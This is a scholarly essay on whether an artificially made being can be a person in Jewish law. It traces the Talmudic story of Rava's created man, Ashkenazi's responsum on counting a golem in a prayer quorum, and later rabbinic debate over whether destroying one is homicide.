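# Whether an artificial being can be a person in Jewish law, from the Talmudic golem to AI

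## The Talmudic story and the legal questions it raises

In Jewish tradition, a golem is a human-shaped being made by a person rather than born. Most of what people know about golems is legend, but rabbis have also treated the golem as a problem in halakha, which is Jewish law as derived from the Torah, the Talmud, the codes and later rulings. They asked whether a man made this way could be one of the ten worshippers that certain prayers need, and whether destroying him would be murder. In recent decades, writers have applied the same arguments to clones, embryos and computers. The discussion starts from a few lines in the Babylonian Talmud, the compilation of rabbinic debate that took shape by about the sixth century.

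The being in the story is called simply *gavra*, Aramaic for "a man". The word "golem" is not in those lines; later readers applied it to him. It occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it seems to mean something like "unformed substance". Elsewhere in the Talmud, it refers to a stage in the making of Adam. In the hour-by-hour account that the Steinsaltz Center reproduces, God gathers Adam's dust in the first hour, shapes a golem in the second, and puts a soul into it only in the fourth.

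### The man who did not answer

The passage is on folio 65b of Sanhedrin, the Talmud's tractate on courts and capital crimes, in a discussion of the magic that Deuteronomy forbids. The rabbis identify the biblical "seeker after the dead" as someone who starves himself and sleeps in a cemetery so that an impure spirit will rest on him. *Cooking the Books* (Redfield, 2011), a close reading of the passage, draws attention to Rabbi Akiva's response, which comes next. Akiva weeps and reasons that if fasting can bring down an impure spirit, it should work even better for a pure one. He says it fails because sins separate people from God (Isaiah 59:2).

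Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian sage, takes a more hopeful view of the same verse. He says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. His argument is brief, but he seems to reason that because Isaiah says iniquity divides people from God, a person without iniquity would not be divided from God and could do what God can do.

The story follows in fewer than twenty-five words of Aramaic. Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira spoke to the man, who did not answer. Rabbi Zeira then told him that he was from the *havraya*, a word whose meaning scholars dispute, and ordered him to return to his dust. Redfield notes that the same verb means both "answer" and "return," so the order is close to a pun on the man's failure to answer.

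English readers often read a longer version of the story. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?*, a collection of sources on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, uses a translation in which Rava makes "a man, a golem, using forces of sanctity". The Aramaic beside it has only "Rava created a man". The translator, Adin Steinsaltz, added the rest as explanation, which his edition mixes with the Talmud's own words.

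The legal debate consists largely of attempts to fill gaps in the passage. The passage does not describe how Rava made the man or give a reason for sending him back to dust. It does not even state that he became dust; after the order, it moves straight on to another story. Tzvi Ashkenazi, the rabbi who turned the episode into a legal question around 1700, took the order as a killing, but Redfield reports that many other interpreters have insisted it was not. The passage also leaves the man's silence unexplained. Most later authorities assumed that he *could not* speak, but disagreed about what that inability showed.

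It is also unclear whether the story supports Rava's claim or undercuts it. The usual reading is that he said the righteous can create and then proved it. Redfield reads the story as undercutting the claim, because the man was mute and therefore incomplete, which implies that his maker was not completely righteous either.

### Colleagues, pietists or magicians

Translators have rendered *havraya* in three ways. In the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Rabbi Zeira says that "one of our colleagues" made the man, and Steinsaltz similarly has one of the Sages. *Practical Kabbalah* quotes a translation by Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism, that reads "You are from the pietists". Dauber's *Three Golems I Have Known* (2023) prints a version with "a creature of the magicians". Idel also glosses the word as "magicians" in *Golems and God*, which differs from his translation.

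Each reading has some support. A word from the same root means "charmer" in the passage of Deuteronomy that the rabbis are discussing, which supports "magicians". Two things support "colleagues": a *haver* is a fellow of a rabbinic study circle, and the Palestinian Talmud, the Babylonian Talmud's older counterpart, mentions Rabbi Zeira in connection with the *havraya*, whom Idel identifies as junior scholars of the academy at Tiberias. "Pietists" comes from such fellows' reputation for strict observance. Redfield suspects that the Talmud's editors wanted the ambiguity, which is possible but hard to test.

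The choice between "magicians" and "colleagues" matters a good deal for the law. If Rabbi Zeira meant "magicians", he may have destroyed the man because he took him for the product of a forbidden art, and his act would show very little about what the man was. If he meant "colleagues", he recognised the work of a respectable scholar and undid it anyway, so the reason must lie in the creature. Either he was not human, or killing him was not homicide, or there was no use in keeping him. Ashkenazi's argument depends on the "colleagues" reading, because he considers whether the man might count as a descendant of the righteous as their handiwork, a question that would not arise if sorcerers had made him.

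### The calf, and why it was not sorcery

Right after the man comes a calf. Rav Hanina and Rav Oshaya, the passage continues, would sit every Sabbath eve and study Sefer Yetzirah, the "Book of Creation", and a calf would be created for them, which they ate. (Translators disagree about whether the calf was third-born, a third grown or three years old in appearance.)

Sefer Yetzirah is a short, cryptic text in which God makes the world out of letters and numbers. In Idel's summary, God hews the Hebrew letters from primordial air and combines them, and at the end Abraham imitates this process. The idea that letters are the raw material of the world also appears in the Talmud, where the sage Rav held that Bezalel, the craftsman of the biblical Tabernacle, knew how to join the letters that God had used to create heaven and earth (Sefaria).

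Scholars disagree sharply about when and where the book was written and whether it was meant as a manual, but later readers used it as one. Dauber quotes instructions from a thirteenth-century commentary ascribed to the much earlier scholar Saadia Gaon. The maker kneads a figure from virgin earth, buries it, draws a circle around it and walks the circle 442 times, reciting one of the book's 221 "alphabets" on each round. Walking backwards and reciting in reverse undoes the work.

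The Talmud connects Sefer Yetzirah only with the calf. Rashi, the standard medieval commentator, supposed that Rava had used it to create the man as well, and later legal writers followed him, asking about "a man created by means of Sefer Yetzirah". Even the calf's connection to the book is a little uncertain, because when the story comes up again two folios later, the two sages are studying *hilkhot yetzirah*, "the laws of creation", which may or may not be the same thing.

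That second mention, on folio 67b, is the closest the Talmud comes to a legal ruling on artificial life. The Torah makes sorcery a capital crime. The Mishnah, the early law code on which the Talmud comments, limits the crime to people who perform a real deed, not those who merely create an illusion. An editor's note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin.7.13* suggests that the "real deed" may mean making a living creature that has no parents. If so, what Hanina and Oshaya did every week would meet the definition of the crime.

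The sage Abaye deals with them by sorting magic into three classes, modeled on the Sabbath laws. In the text on Sefaria, real sorcery is punished by stoning, deceiving the eye is forbidden but carries no penalty, and some acts are permitted outright. His example of a permitted act is creating the calf, and he gives no reason for permitting it.

Later writers have offered at least two ways to distinguish the sages' act of creation from sorcery. On one account, sorcery uses forces of impurity, while the sages used the divine letters. *Golem Mythical Creature or Historical Fact* repeats this account for a popular audience. The other comes from Menahem Meiri, a thirteenth-century rationalist from Provence. As Grossman (2024) translates him in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, nothing done by natural means is sorcery, and this would be true even if people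 knew how to produce creatures without sexual reproduction, which he had read in books of natural science was not impossible.

The contemporary authority Asher Weiss finds Meiri's view baffling. He accepts that the sages created life by mystical means but denies that anyone could do it by natural ones, citing a midrash (a rabbinic elaboration of Scripture) according to which all the people in the world together could not give a soul to a gnat. Grossman is unpersuaded, partly because a single midrash is a weak basis for a doctrine. I think the dispute is too old to simply call Grossman right, but Meiri's reading at least explains why the exemption exists.

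Whichever explanation is right, Abaye's ruling concerns the makers. It clears Hanina and Oshaya of sorcery but does not settle what they had made. They ate it, which suggests they took it for an ordinary calf. The only comparable clue about the man is how Rabbi Zeira treated him.

The story need not be taken literally. According to a reader's comment on the *Q&A* page of the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, the eleventh-century commentator Rabbenu Hananel held that Rava's man was an optical illusion. Abraham himself thinks these stories could be metaphors. On either view there was nobody to kill, so the legal question arises only for those who assume that the man was real.

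### Four questions that come apart

Suppose, then, that he was real. "What is his status?" sounds like one question, but in Jewish law it is at least four:

1. Is he human, as opposed to an animal or an object?
2. Is he Jewish?
3. Is he bound by the commandments?
4. Is killing him homicide? "Person" is a convenient word for any being of which this is true.

Ordinary cases show why answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A Jewish girl of five is a human being, and killing her is murder; the Mishnah holds a killer liable even for an infant one day old. Yet the commandments do not bind her until she is twelve (thirteen for a boy), although her parents should train her in them.

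A non-Jew is human but not Jewish. The third question has no plain yes or no answer, because on the traditional view a non-Jew must keep the seven commandments given to Noah for all humanity rather than the 613 that bind Israel. Killing a non-Jew is bloodshed, since in Genesis 9:6 God warns Noah and his sons against shedding human blood, long before there were any Israelites. In Maimonides' twelfth-century code, however, a human court does not execute a Jew for killing a non-Jew, though the act remains forbidden. So a ruling that no court would punish the destruction of a golem would not show that anyone may destroy one.

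The most instructive case is the *heresh*, the deaf-mute of classical law. The ancient rabbis presumed that someone who could neither hear nor speak lacked legal competence, and they exempted him from the commandments along with children and the insane. Yet they did not doubt that he was human or that killing him was murder. The silence of Rava's man is therefore not enough on its own to show that he was not a person, and the argument needs a further step. Grossman reports that Gershon Hanokh Leiner of Radzyn, a nineteenth-century Hasidic rabbi, proposed one. Leiner argued that the deaf-mute has the essential capacity for speech but cannot exercise it, while Rava's man never had it.

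In all three cases the first and fourth answers agree: the being is human, and killing it is homicide. It is much less obvious that they must agree for a being nobody gave birth to, and much of the later argument is about whether they must.

Writers on the golem do not always separate the question of whether it is human from the question of whether it is Jewish. Grossman summarizes a group of authorities as assuming that Rava's man was "not fully human (or at least not considered a Jew)". The second conclusion is very different from the first, because it would leave him with all the protection that a non-Jew has. Avraham Yeshayah Karelitz, the twentieth-century authority known as the Hazon Ish, was more careful, answering the two questions separately and with different degrees of confidence. In Grossman's translation, he wrote that such a being seems to have none of the rights of a Jew, and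 "likely none of the rights of Man".

### How the story became a case

For centuries, these distinctions had no practical use. *Brave New Golems*, in the Jewish Review of Books, describes the tale of Rava's man as an isolated story that later rabbinic literature largely ignored. It also cites Gershom Scholem, the founder of the academic study of Jewish mysticism, for the view that golem-making in medieval France and Germany was mainly a mystical exercise that did not produce a servant.

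Tzvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718) was a descendant of Elijah of Chelm, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi reputed to have made a golem. Ashkenazi wrote only that people had testified to it. His son Jacob Emden passed on a fuller story, in which the golem had a parchment with the divine name fastened to its forehead and kept growing larger and stronger, until Elijah feared the havoc it might cause. He tore the parchment away, and the golem collapsed like a clod of earth but scratched his face as it fell.

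Dauber quotes this story as if it came from Ashkenazi's own ruling, but the Hebrew text of the ruling on Sefaria does not contain it. The plot is also not unique to Elijah. Triple Ampersand (2022) quotes a legend in which the people of a household make a golem that gains weight every day, become afraid of it, and destroy it by erasing the first letter of *emet* ("truth") on its forehead to leave *met* ("dead"). Emden's version therefore looks like a folktale that came to be told about his ancestor. Although it is poor evidence that Elijah made anything, it is good evidence that the family believed a man had recently been made and that this could happen again.

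The more famous legend, in which Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a golem to protect the city's Jews, first appeared in print in the nineteenth century, more than two hundred years after Loew's death. It is absent from the legal sources.

Ashkenazi took up the question in a responsum, a rabbi's written, reasoned answer to a legal question. Jewish law uses responsa for cases that the codes did not foresee, and rabbis still write them. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Nevins (2019) follows the old question-and-answer form but adds a committee vote (18 to 0). Nevins asks separately whether a robot could perform a commandment, be a person, or be a Jew.

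Ashkenazi asked a narrower question than any of these, which was whether a man made through Sefer Yetzirah could count in a *minyan*, the quorum of ten adult Jews (in traditional law, ten men) required for certain congregational prayers, such as the kaddish. He concluded that the man could not count. But exclusion from a minyan is compatible with almost any status. An adult Jewish woman, for example, does not count in traditional law, though she is human, Jewish, bound by most of the commandments and fully protected by the law of homicide. A "yes" would have implied much more, because only a Jew can be one of the ten.

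## Whether a golem counts in a prayer quorum

In responsum 93 of his *Chakham Tzvi* (Amsterdam, 1712), Ashkenazi considers whether a man like Rava's can count toward the ten needed for kaddish and *kedusha*, the congregation's proclamation of God's holiness. Leviticus 22:32, in which God says "I shall be sanctified within the children of Israel", is evidence against counting him. The rabbis derived the need for ten from this verse, so the ten have to be Israelites, and it is hard to see how a man made from dust could be one.

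### The orphan and the works of the righteous

The case for counting the golem starts from the Talmud's teaching that Scripture regards anyone who raises an orphan at home as if he had borne the child (Sanhedrin 19b). The Talmud draws this lesson from 2 Samuel 21:8, which attributes five sons to Michal, the daughter of King Saul, though her sister Merab bore them and Michal raised them. Ashkenazi adds that the handiwork of the righteous is their offspring. By this reasoning, Rava might count as the father of the man he made, and the man would then belong to the children of Israel.

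The lesson about orphans sounds more like praise for foster parents than a rule of law, but Grossman collects several legal consequences that authorities have drawn from it. The least controversial is that the word "son" in a contract can cover an adopted son, a rule Moses Isserles included in his sixteenth-century glosses to the standard code. The rule concerns what people mean by their words and does not change who anyone's father is. Shlomo Kluger, a nineteenth-century rabbi of Brody in Galicia, went further and suggested that a man might fulfil the commandment to be fruitful and multiply by raising an orphan.

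Kluger conceded that an orphan "is still not the same as an actual child". Yaakov Ariel, a contemporary Israeli rabbi, rules that adoption does not fulfil the commandment, and other recent writers treat Kluger's view as his alone. Shlomo Aviner, another contemporary rabbi, cites Kluger without objection, but only to show that adoption is worthy.

Even if Kluger was right, his argument concerns whether the adoptive father has done his duty, but Ashkenazi needs the golem's own status to change. Merab's sons were Israelites before Michal took them in, so their case does not show that adoption can make someone Jewish. When a Jewish couple adopts a non-Jewish baby today, the baby becomes Jewish through conversion, not through being raised in a Jewish home. Even a biological father does not pass on Jewish status, which in traditional law comes from the mother. Ashkenazi does not discuss any of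 this, perhaps because he was only setting out one side of a question he meant to resolve another way.

Grossman suggests that Ashkenazi's claim about the righteous comes from Rashi's comment on Genesis 6:9, where the Bible introduces Noah's offspring but calls him a righteous man before naming any sons. Rashi explains that the chief offspring of the righteous are their good deeds. Ashkenazi's phrase, "the work of their hands", can also cover an object they made. But the calf that Hanina and Oshaya made was the work of righteous hands too, and they ate it, so the principle could make a creature Jewish only if it was already human. Gershon Hanokh Leiner, who accepted Ashkenazi's argument, applied it to an artificial man complete enough to be fully human.

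### What Rabbi Zeira's act proves

Ashkenazi decides the question from the end of the Talmudic story. His argument has five steps:

1. Rabbi Zeira killed the man.
2. This was not bloodshed, because Ashkenazi reads Genesis 9:6 as covering only a human who formed inside another human.
3. Even so, Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed something that had a use.
4. A man who could complete a quorum would have had a use.
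5. So the man could not complete a quorum.

Popular accounts tend to replace this with a simpler argument. According to Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025), Ashkenazi concluded that the creature had never been fully human because nobody considered Rabbi Zeira a murderer. Jewish Link (2025) similarly reports that he inferred from the killing that a golem is not truly alive. But Ashkenazi sets homicide aside at the second step of his reasoning. He needs the argument from usefulness because he thinks Rabbi Zeira could have killed the man without committing murder.

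Ashkenazi also assumes that Rabbi Zeira acted correctly. A reader commenting on *Golems, forgeries and images of disrobed women in rabbinic literature* (On the Main Line, 2010) found it interesting that Ashkenazi does not consider the alternative, that Rabbi Zeira thought killing a golem was murder and did it anyway. Rabbis writing responsa normally treat a Talmudic sage's conduct as evidence of the law, as Ashkenazi does here.

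The third step is the weakest. The man already had a use, since Rava could send him to another scholar's house and he would get there, but Rabbi Zeira destroyed him anyway. Ashkenazi's argument therefore works only if a sacred use would have stopped Rabbi Zeira when an ordinary one did not. That is plausible, but nothing in the story supports it. A tenth man is also useful only when exactly nine others are present, and a scholar with many colleagues might rarely have needed one.

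Hayim Yosef David Azulai (the Hida), a leading eighteenth-century authority, replied more directly. Grossman reports that he suggested Rabbi Zeira may have destroyed the man because he was dangerous. In that case, Rabbi Zeira would have had a reason to destroy him even if he was eligible for a quorum.

The Talmud mentions no danger, only that the man failed to answer. But Ashkenazi claims that the destruction *proves* the man had no use, so Azulai needs only a credible alternative explanation to defeat the proof. Ashkenazi's own family had a story that contained one. In the story, which Emden said he had heard from his father, Elijah of Chelm destroyed his golem because he was afraid of what it would do, and whether it could join a quorum played no part in his decision.

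Tzadok ha-Kohen of Lublin, a nineteenth-century Hasidic master, used that family story to develop Azulai's suggestion. In a journal of things revealed to him in dreams, he wrote that people should make such creatures only for a particular need and return them to dust immediately afterward. He thought this also explained why Hanina and Oshaya made their calf on the eve of the Sabbath, since a calf made earlier in the week would have kept growing and become harmful. J. David Bleich, a scholar of Jewish law quoted in a Sefaria source sheet, reads Tzadok as concluding that Rava must have had some purpose for the man that the Talmud does not disclose, and that the man's destruction is no evidence that he was not human.

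Even if Ashkenazi's argument withstands these objections, it would show only that Rava's man could not count, and he did not speak. The codes exclude a deaf-mute from the quorum, and some authorities, including Emden, compared Rava's man with one. If his silence disqualified him, we cannot infer from his case whether a golem that answers when spoken to would count.

An article in Jewish Link calls the reasoning "hardly rigorous" because it rests on narrative passages that nobody has to take literally. The criticism seems fair, and it applies to Michal's sons as much as to Rava's man. The ruling still entered mainstream practical law. Bais HaVaad, an institute of Jewish law, notes that the *Mishnah Berurah*, a widely used commentary on the laws of daily life, refers to it.

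### The slave and the brothers

Later writers looked for better proofs that a golem does not count. An article in *Olam Hahalachah* (2025), a Jewish law bulletin, sets out two.

The first proof comes from Rabbi Eliezer, who found fewer than ten men in the synagogue and freed his slave to complete the quorum (Gittin 38b). The rabbis read Leviticus 25:46 as a command to keep non-Jewish slaves permanently, so he seems to have set aside a biblical law to do this. If a golem could count, he could have made one instead. Azulai found this argument in the writings of Judah Leib Katz, who added that Rabbi Eliezer was known for his mystical powers.

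Azulai accepted the ruling but was not convinced by this argument for it. Rabbi Eliezer might have been too pious to make a man. The preparation might also take too long when a congregation is waiting. And according to Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century commentator, the law forbids freeing a slave only when the owner does it as a gift. Rabbi Eliezer freed his slave to meet a need of his own, which is more like accepting payment for him, so he broke no law and had nothing to gain by making a golem instead.

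*Olam Hahalachah* adds that making a man might violate the Sabbath. Asher ben Yehiel, a medieval authority, connected the episode with a special Torah reading that takes place on a Sabbath, and making a man might count as building, one of the kinds of work forbidden on that day. Rashi applies this category to living bodies because Genesis describes God as "building" Adam's rib into a woman.

The other proof comes from a midrash in which Joseph's brothers want to impose a ban on anyone who tells their father that they sold Joseph. A ban needs ten, and with Reuben and Benjamin absent there are only nine, so they include God as the tenth. A handwritten note in the margin of a copy of *Chakham Tzvi* argues that the brothers, who supposedly knew Sefer Yetzirah, could have made a tenth man, and since they did not, a man made that way must not have counted.

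The reply in *Olam Hahalachah* draws on Solomon ibn Adret, a thirteenth-century authority from Barcelona. He concluded that Hanina and Oshaya made their calf only on the eve of the Sabbath because the art works best, or perhaps only, on a Friday, when God created animals. (Tzadok explains the same detail differently.) God also created man on a Friday, so if the brothers sold Joseph on any other day, they could not have made a tenth man.

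These proofs have the same weakness as Ashkenazi's own. They infer what a golem is from what a righteous person did or failed to do, but that person may have had other reasons.

### Not Jewish, or not human?

Ashkenazi argues that the golem does not count, but as Grossman points out, he never says what disqualifies it. It might be ineligible because it is not Jewish, or because it is not human at all.

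Readers have often supplied their own reasons for excluding the golem. The translation in Sefaria's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?* adds in brackets that the golem was not at Mount Sinai. According to Jewish Journal, Ashkenazi noted that the golem was not born from a woman and *therefore* could not be Jewish. In the Hebrew, he mentions birth from a woman only to explain why killing the golem was not bloodshed.

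*Olam Hahalachah* makes a good case that he took the man to be human. He asks whether the man belongs to the children of Israel, which would be a strange question to ask about something he regarded as a mere piece of flesh. On this reading, the golem does not count in the quorum because he is not Jewish.

Yosie Levine, Ashkenazi's recent biographer, reads him the other way. Jewish Journal quotes Levine's summary that the golem "might have been alive, but it was little more than a soulless brute". That summary goes well beyond the responsum, in which Ashkenazi does not mention souls.

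According to Grossman, Ashkenazi later added support for his ruling in an addendum, which appears in a volume of his son Meshulam's writings. There he cites Moses Cordovero, a sixteenth-century kabbalist, who held that Rava's man had "neither neshamah nor nefesh nor ruah, but mere life". (The three Hebrew words name levels of soul.)

The addendum makes it more likely that Ashkenazi thought the golem was not human, but it also makes his original question harder to understand. He may have changed his mind after reading Cordovero, or he may have welcomed a supporting text without rechecking his premises. In a passage on the same Sefaria sheet as his account of Tzadok, Bleich lists the authorities who give a golem the status of an animal and includes Ashkenazi only as "possibly" one of them. The evidence does not seem to justify more confidence.

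Someone can think the golem had no soul and still be unsure whether it counts. The main code counts a sleeping man toward the ten, but some authorities disagreed on the grounds that the soul departs during sleep. Yehuda Assad, a nineteenth-century Hungarian rabbi, argued that anyone who excludes a sleeper for that reason must certainly exclude a creature that never had a soul. Since Ashkenazi was in doubt about the golem, Assad reasoned, he must have agreed with those who count the sleeper.

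### Tzadok's argument from obligation

Tzadok gave the kind of reason that Ashkenazi left out. He argued that even if a golem is human and Jewish because a righteous Jew made him, he cannot count in the quorum, because the commandments do not bind him. God gives many of them with the words "Speak to the Children of Israel", and in Tzadok's view those words do not apply to a being who has no living soul and no afterlife in which to receive reward or punishment.

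Tzadok reasons that someone who is not bound by the commandments cannot join a quorum of people who are. This resembles a rule in the Mishnah (Rosh Hashanah 3:8) that people who have no duty of their own cannot perform it on behalf of others, which is why a child may not blow the ram's horn for the congregation.

This argument is better than Ashkenazi's in that it does not depend on guessing why Rabbi Zeira destroyed the golem, and it would exclude even a golem who spoke fluently. Its weak point is the claim about the soul. Nobody can observe whether a creature will have an afterlife, and someone who doubts that golems lack one has no reason to accept that the commandments do not apply to them.

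Bleich and Grossman differ slightly on Tzadok's own view of the golem. Bleich writes that Tzadok "seems to accept" that the creature is human and a Jew, while Grossman reports that Tzadok gave the man Rava created the status of a non-Jewish human. The two accounts are consistent if Tzadok granted the golem's Jewishness only for the sake of argument, as Grossman presents it.

### What a quorum ruling can show

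Being left out of the ten is weak evidence that someone is not a person, as the case of women showed. Boys under thirteen do not ordinarily count either, though the codes record a dispute over whether a boy of six or more who understands to whom he is praying may serve as the tenth. Both sides assumed that killing him would be murder.

Rabbi Eliezer's slave is the clearest example of a person who did not count in a prayer quorum. He did not count when he walked into the synagogue, but he did once his master freed him. Although this changed his legal standing, killing him would have been a capital crime both before and after, so he was a person throughout. If the golem's only defect is that he is not Jewish, he could be a person too. Ashkenazi therefore had to turn to a different verse to argue that Rabbi Zeira had not shed human blood.

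## Whether destroying a golem is homicide

Rabbi Zeira told the man Rava had created to return to dust, but hardly any writer on the golem thinks this was murder. The usual reason is that a pious teacher of Jewish law would not have murdered anyone. Navon (2025), in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, notes that the Talmud elsewhere counts Rabbi Zeira among four "pious" men of Babylonia.

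This inference doesn't explain why Rabbi Zeira was innocent, and writers who agree that he was disagree widely about the reason. The reason matters for any later golem. If he was innocent because the man could not speak, the law might protect a golem that speaks, but speech would make no difference if he was innocent because the man had no mother.

The inference also depends on Rabbi Zeira having known that the man was artificial. The man's silence alone could not have justified destroying him, as the case of the deaf-mute shows. Bleich (1998), in *Cloning*, concludes that Rabbi Zeira must have known before he tried to talk to the man. Navon finds the same view in Gershon Hanokh Leiner, for whom the conversation was only a last check. He also considers whether Rabbi Zeira could somehow perceive if the man had an inner capacity for speech. The Talmud's account is too brief to settle how he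 knew.

### Explanations of Rabbi Zeira's innocence

Rabbenu Hananel's reading implies the simplest explanation, that the man was an illusion and there was nobody to kill. Shem Tov ibn Shaprut, a fourteenth-century Spanish commentator, thought that Rava had conjured up the illusion to test Rabbi Zeira, who saw through it. Joseph Rosen, a Talmudist who died in 1936, accepted that something was there, but held that a creature made through Sefer Yetzirah has no existence that Jewish law can recognise. He gave this as the reason Rabbi Zeira returned it to dust. Bleich points out that, taken literally, Rosen's view could make it permissible to cut a golem's hair or trim its nails on the Sabbath.

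A related explanation is that Rabbi Zeira's order, "return to your dust," undid a spell. Navon, citing Asher Weiss, remarks that these words would have done nothing to a real human being. If so, Rabbi Zeira ran no risk of killing a mute stranger by mistake.

It does not follow that the man who returned to dust was not a person. A substance that kills only people with a rare allergy leaves everyone else unharmed, but deliberately giving it to someone with the allergy is still murder. To get from "it was a spell" to "it was not a killing", one has to add that the man had no life of his own apart from the spell. That is a claim about what he was, and it needs its own support. (Moses Cordovero made a claim of this sort, holding that a golem does not die as an animal does but returns to its element.)

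Jacob Emden based his answer on the kind of life a golem has. His responsum, which Nevins reprints in Hebrew, begins with the deaf-mute, the insane and the child. Emden writes that they are certainly Jews for every purpose apart from the commandments, and that whoever kills them is liable, even though they cannot join a quorum. He ranks the golem below them because they have at least a weak understanding and it has none. He then cites *Hesed le-Avraham*, by the early seventeenth-century kabbalist Abraham Azulai, for the view that a golem has only an animal's vitality. He concludes that killing a golem is no transgression at all, because it is an animal in human shape, like the calf that Hanina and Oshaya made.

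No one supposes that the two sages did wrong by eating their calf, so if the man was the same kind of thing, Rabbi Zeira needs no more defence than they do. But people ask about the man and not the calf because he looked human and could carry out an errand. Emden sets those facts aside by arguing that the man did not understand speech and only followed gestures, as a trained dog does. His explanation is only as strong as that argument, and it would not cover a golem that plainly understood speech.

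Leiner reached the same result for Rava's man. In Grossman's translation, he says that because the creature is not perfectly human, "it is considered merely as a beast in human form", and killing it is permissible. But he thought a more righteous maker than Rava could have made a real man, so he permitted killing only creatures as defective as Rava's.

The Hida suggested that Rabbi Zeira acted because he feared the man would become dangerous. That fear explains why he wanted the man gone, but if the man was a person, it does not explain why the law allowed killing him. Jewish law permits killing a pursuer to save the person he is chasing, but Rava's man was not chasing anyone.

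Unlike all of these, Tzvi Ashkenazi's explanation works even if the man was human. Bleich says that Ashkenazi assumes he was, at least at the start of his discussion, and therefore had to find another defence for Rabbi Zeira. Bleich also suspects a family motive, since Ashkenazi's ancestor Elijah of Chelm had destroyed a golem too.

### "A man within a man"

Ashkenazi found his defence in Genesis 9:6, *shofekh dam ha-adam ba-adam damo yishafekh*, which English Bibles usually translate along the lines of "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed." The prefix in *ba-adam* can mean "by" or "in", and because the biblical text has no commas, the word can belong to either half of the sentence. The usual translation puts it in the second half, where it identifies who will punish the killer. If it belongs to the first half instead, the killer is someone who has shed the blood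 of "a man in a man".

The Talmud uses this second reading in Sanhedrin 57b, a few pages before the story of Rava's man. In a discussion of the law that binds non-Jews, it reports in the name of Rabbi Ishmael that a non-Jew is liable to death even for killing a fetus. It derives this from the verse by taking "a man within a man" to mean a fetus in its mother's womb.

On the same page, another teacher also reads the word as "in" but attaches it to the second half of the verse, and learns from it that the killer is to be executed by strangulation, which sheds no blood outside the body. In a recent unpublished paper that Nevins cites, Nadav Berman Shifman reads the word as "by man" and argues against autonomous weapons on the ground that only human beings may shed human blood.

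In *Chakham Tzvi 93*, Ashkenazi reads the verse as making a killer liable only for killing "a human who was formed within a human", meaning a fetus formed in its mother's womb. Rava's man was not formed in a woman's womb, so the verse does not cover him. Ashkenazi concedes in a parenthesis that the verse has other interpretations.

Ashkenazi's reading departs further from the Talmud's than it may seem. Rabbi Ishmael takes "man within a man" to describe where the fetus is when someone kills it, while Ashkenazi takes it to mean that the victim was formed within a man at some point in the past. He needs this change because a verse that protected only people who are inside someone else would protect only fetuses. His version includes everyone who was ever a fetus and excludes anyone who never was. But this reading is not in the Talmud, and he offers no argument for it beyond the wording of the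 verse.

### Objections to the reading

According to Navon, Weiss considers Ashkenazi's claim entirely without precedent. That matters in a legal tradition that reasons from precedent, but it should matter little here because earlier legal writers had mostly ignored the question Ashkenazi was asking. Several later authorities, including Natan Gestetner and Daniel Tirani, repeated his claim.

Bleich makes a better objection, based on the text. He says the rabbis took the verse's odd wording as a hint that the ban on homicide also covers "a man within a man", and did not mean that phrase as the verse's literal sense. The verse would then mean that whoever sheds the blood of *even* a man within a man shall have his own blood shed. On this reading, a victim does not have to be inside a mother for the killing to be homicide. The Talmud's wording supports him, because it reports Rabbi Ishmael as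 saying that non-Jews are liable "even" for fetuses, which suggests that the rule extends protection to the unborn without withdrawing it from anyone else.

Bleich's other textual objection is that Genesis 9:6 belongs to the seven commandments given to Noah, while the commandments given to Israel prohibit murder in different verses, such as "You shall not murder" in the Ten Commandments. Even if Genesis 9:6 contained an exception for people without mothers, only a non-Jew could rely on it, so it would not have applied to Rabbi Zeira, who was a Jew.

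One might answer that the law given at Sinai took over the older prohibition along with its definition of a victim. Bleich replies that many authorities, with some significant exceptions, hold that feticide is homicide for a non-Jew but not for a Jew. On their view, the verse's extension to the unborn did not carry over, so it is hard to see why a limitation drawn from the same word should have. This argument will not persuade the minority who think that feticide is homicide for Jews as well.

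Jewish Link notes that Leiner considered whether a golem's corpse conveys ritual impurity, in a work on that subject. He objected that if the law protects only those born of a human mother, anyone could have murdered Adam with impunity. He thought this absurd, particularly because God had made Adam the model of a human being.

Eve is in nearly the same position. God built her from Adam's rib, so she arguably came out of a human body, but Ashkenazi specifies a mother's womb, and she did not form in one.

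A defender of Ashkenazi could reply that God spoke to Noah long after Adam and Eve had died, so nobody could have used the verse to excuse killing them, and every human being born since has had a mother. This reply avoids an absurd reading of the verse, but it doesn't answer Leiner's main point. Killing Adam would have been murder, so having a mother cannot be what makes killing a human being wrong.

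The end of the verse adds to the difficulty, because it explains the prohibition by saying that God made man in his image, which refers back to the creation of the first human beings in Genesis 1. A definition of human life that excluded Adam and Eve would be odd in a law that protects human life because of how God made them.

Navon reports that Bleich shows the reading to be invalid, but Bleich is a little more cautious, saying only that the rabbis' interpretation "may well be understood" as adding a case. Still, the objections together seem to me much stronger than the case for the reading. The verse can have the meaning Ashkenazi gives it, but nothing requires that meaning, and much in the verse and its context counts against it.

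Ashkenazi could give up the reading without losing his ruling about the quorum. If killing any human being, with or without a mother, is murder, then Rabbi Zeira's conduct directly shows that Rava's man was not human, and a being that is not human cannot be one of the ten Israelites in a quorum. Popular accounts already attribute this shorter argument to him. But he would have to give up a possibility he seems to have wanted to keep open, that the man was human and Rabbi Zeira was still innocent.

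### What the exemption implies about the golem

*Darkei Teshuvah*, a digest of rulings on the dietary laws by Tzvi Hirsch Shapira of Munkács, takes up that possibility. (Bleich credits the passage to Shapira's son, Chaim Elazar.) Ashkenazi looked for a verse to excuse the killing of a golem, which nobody would do for a calf, because the law of homicide doesn't cover calves. He must therefore have thought that without the verse the killing would have been bloodshed, which can only be committed against a human being. So on Ashkenazi's view the golem is human in at least some respect, even though killing it is not murder.

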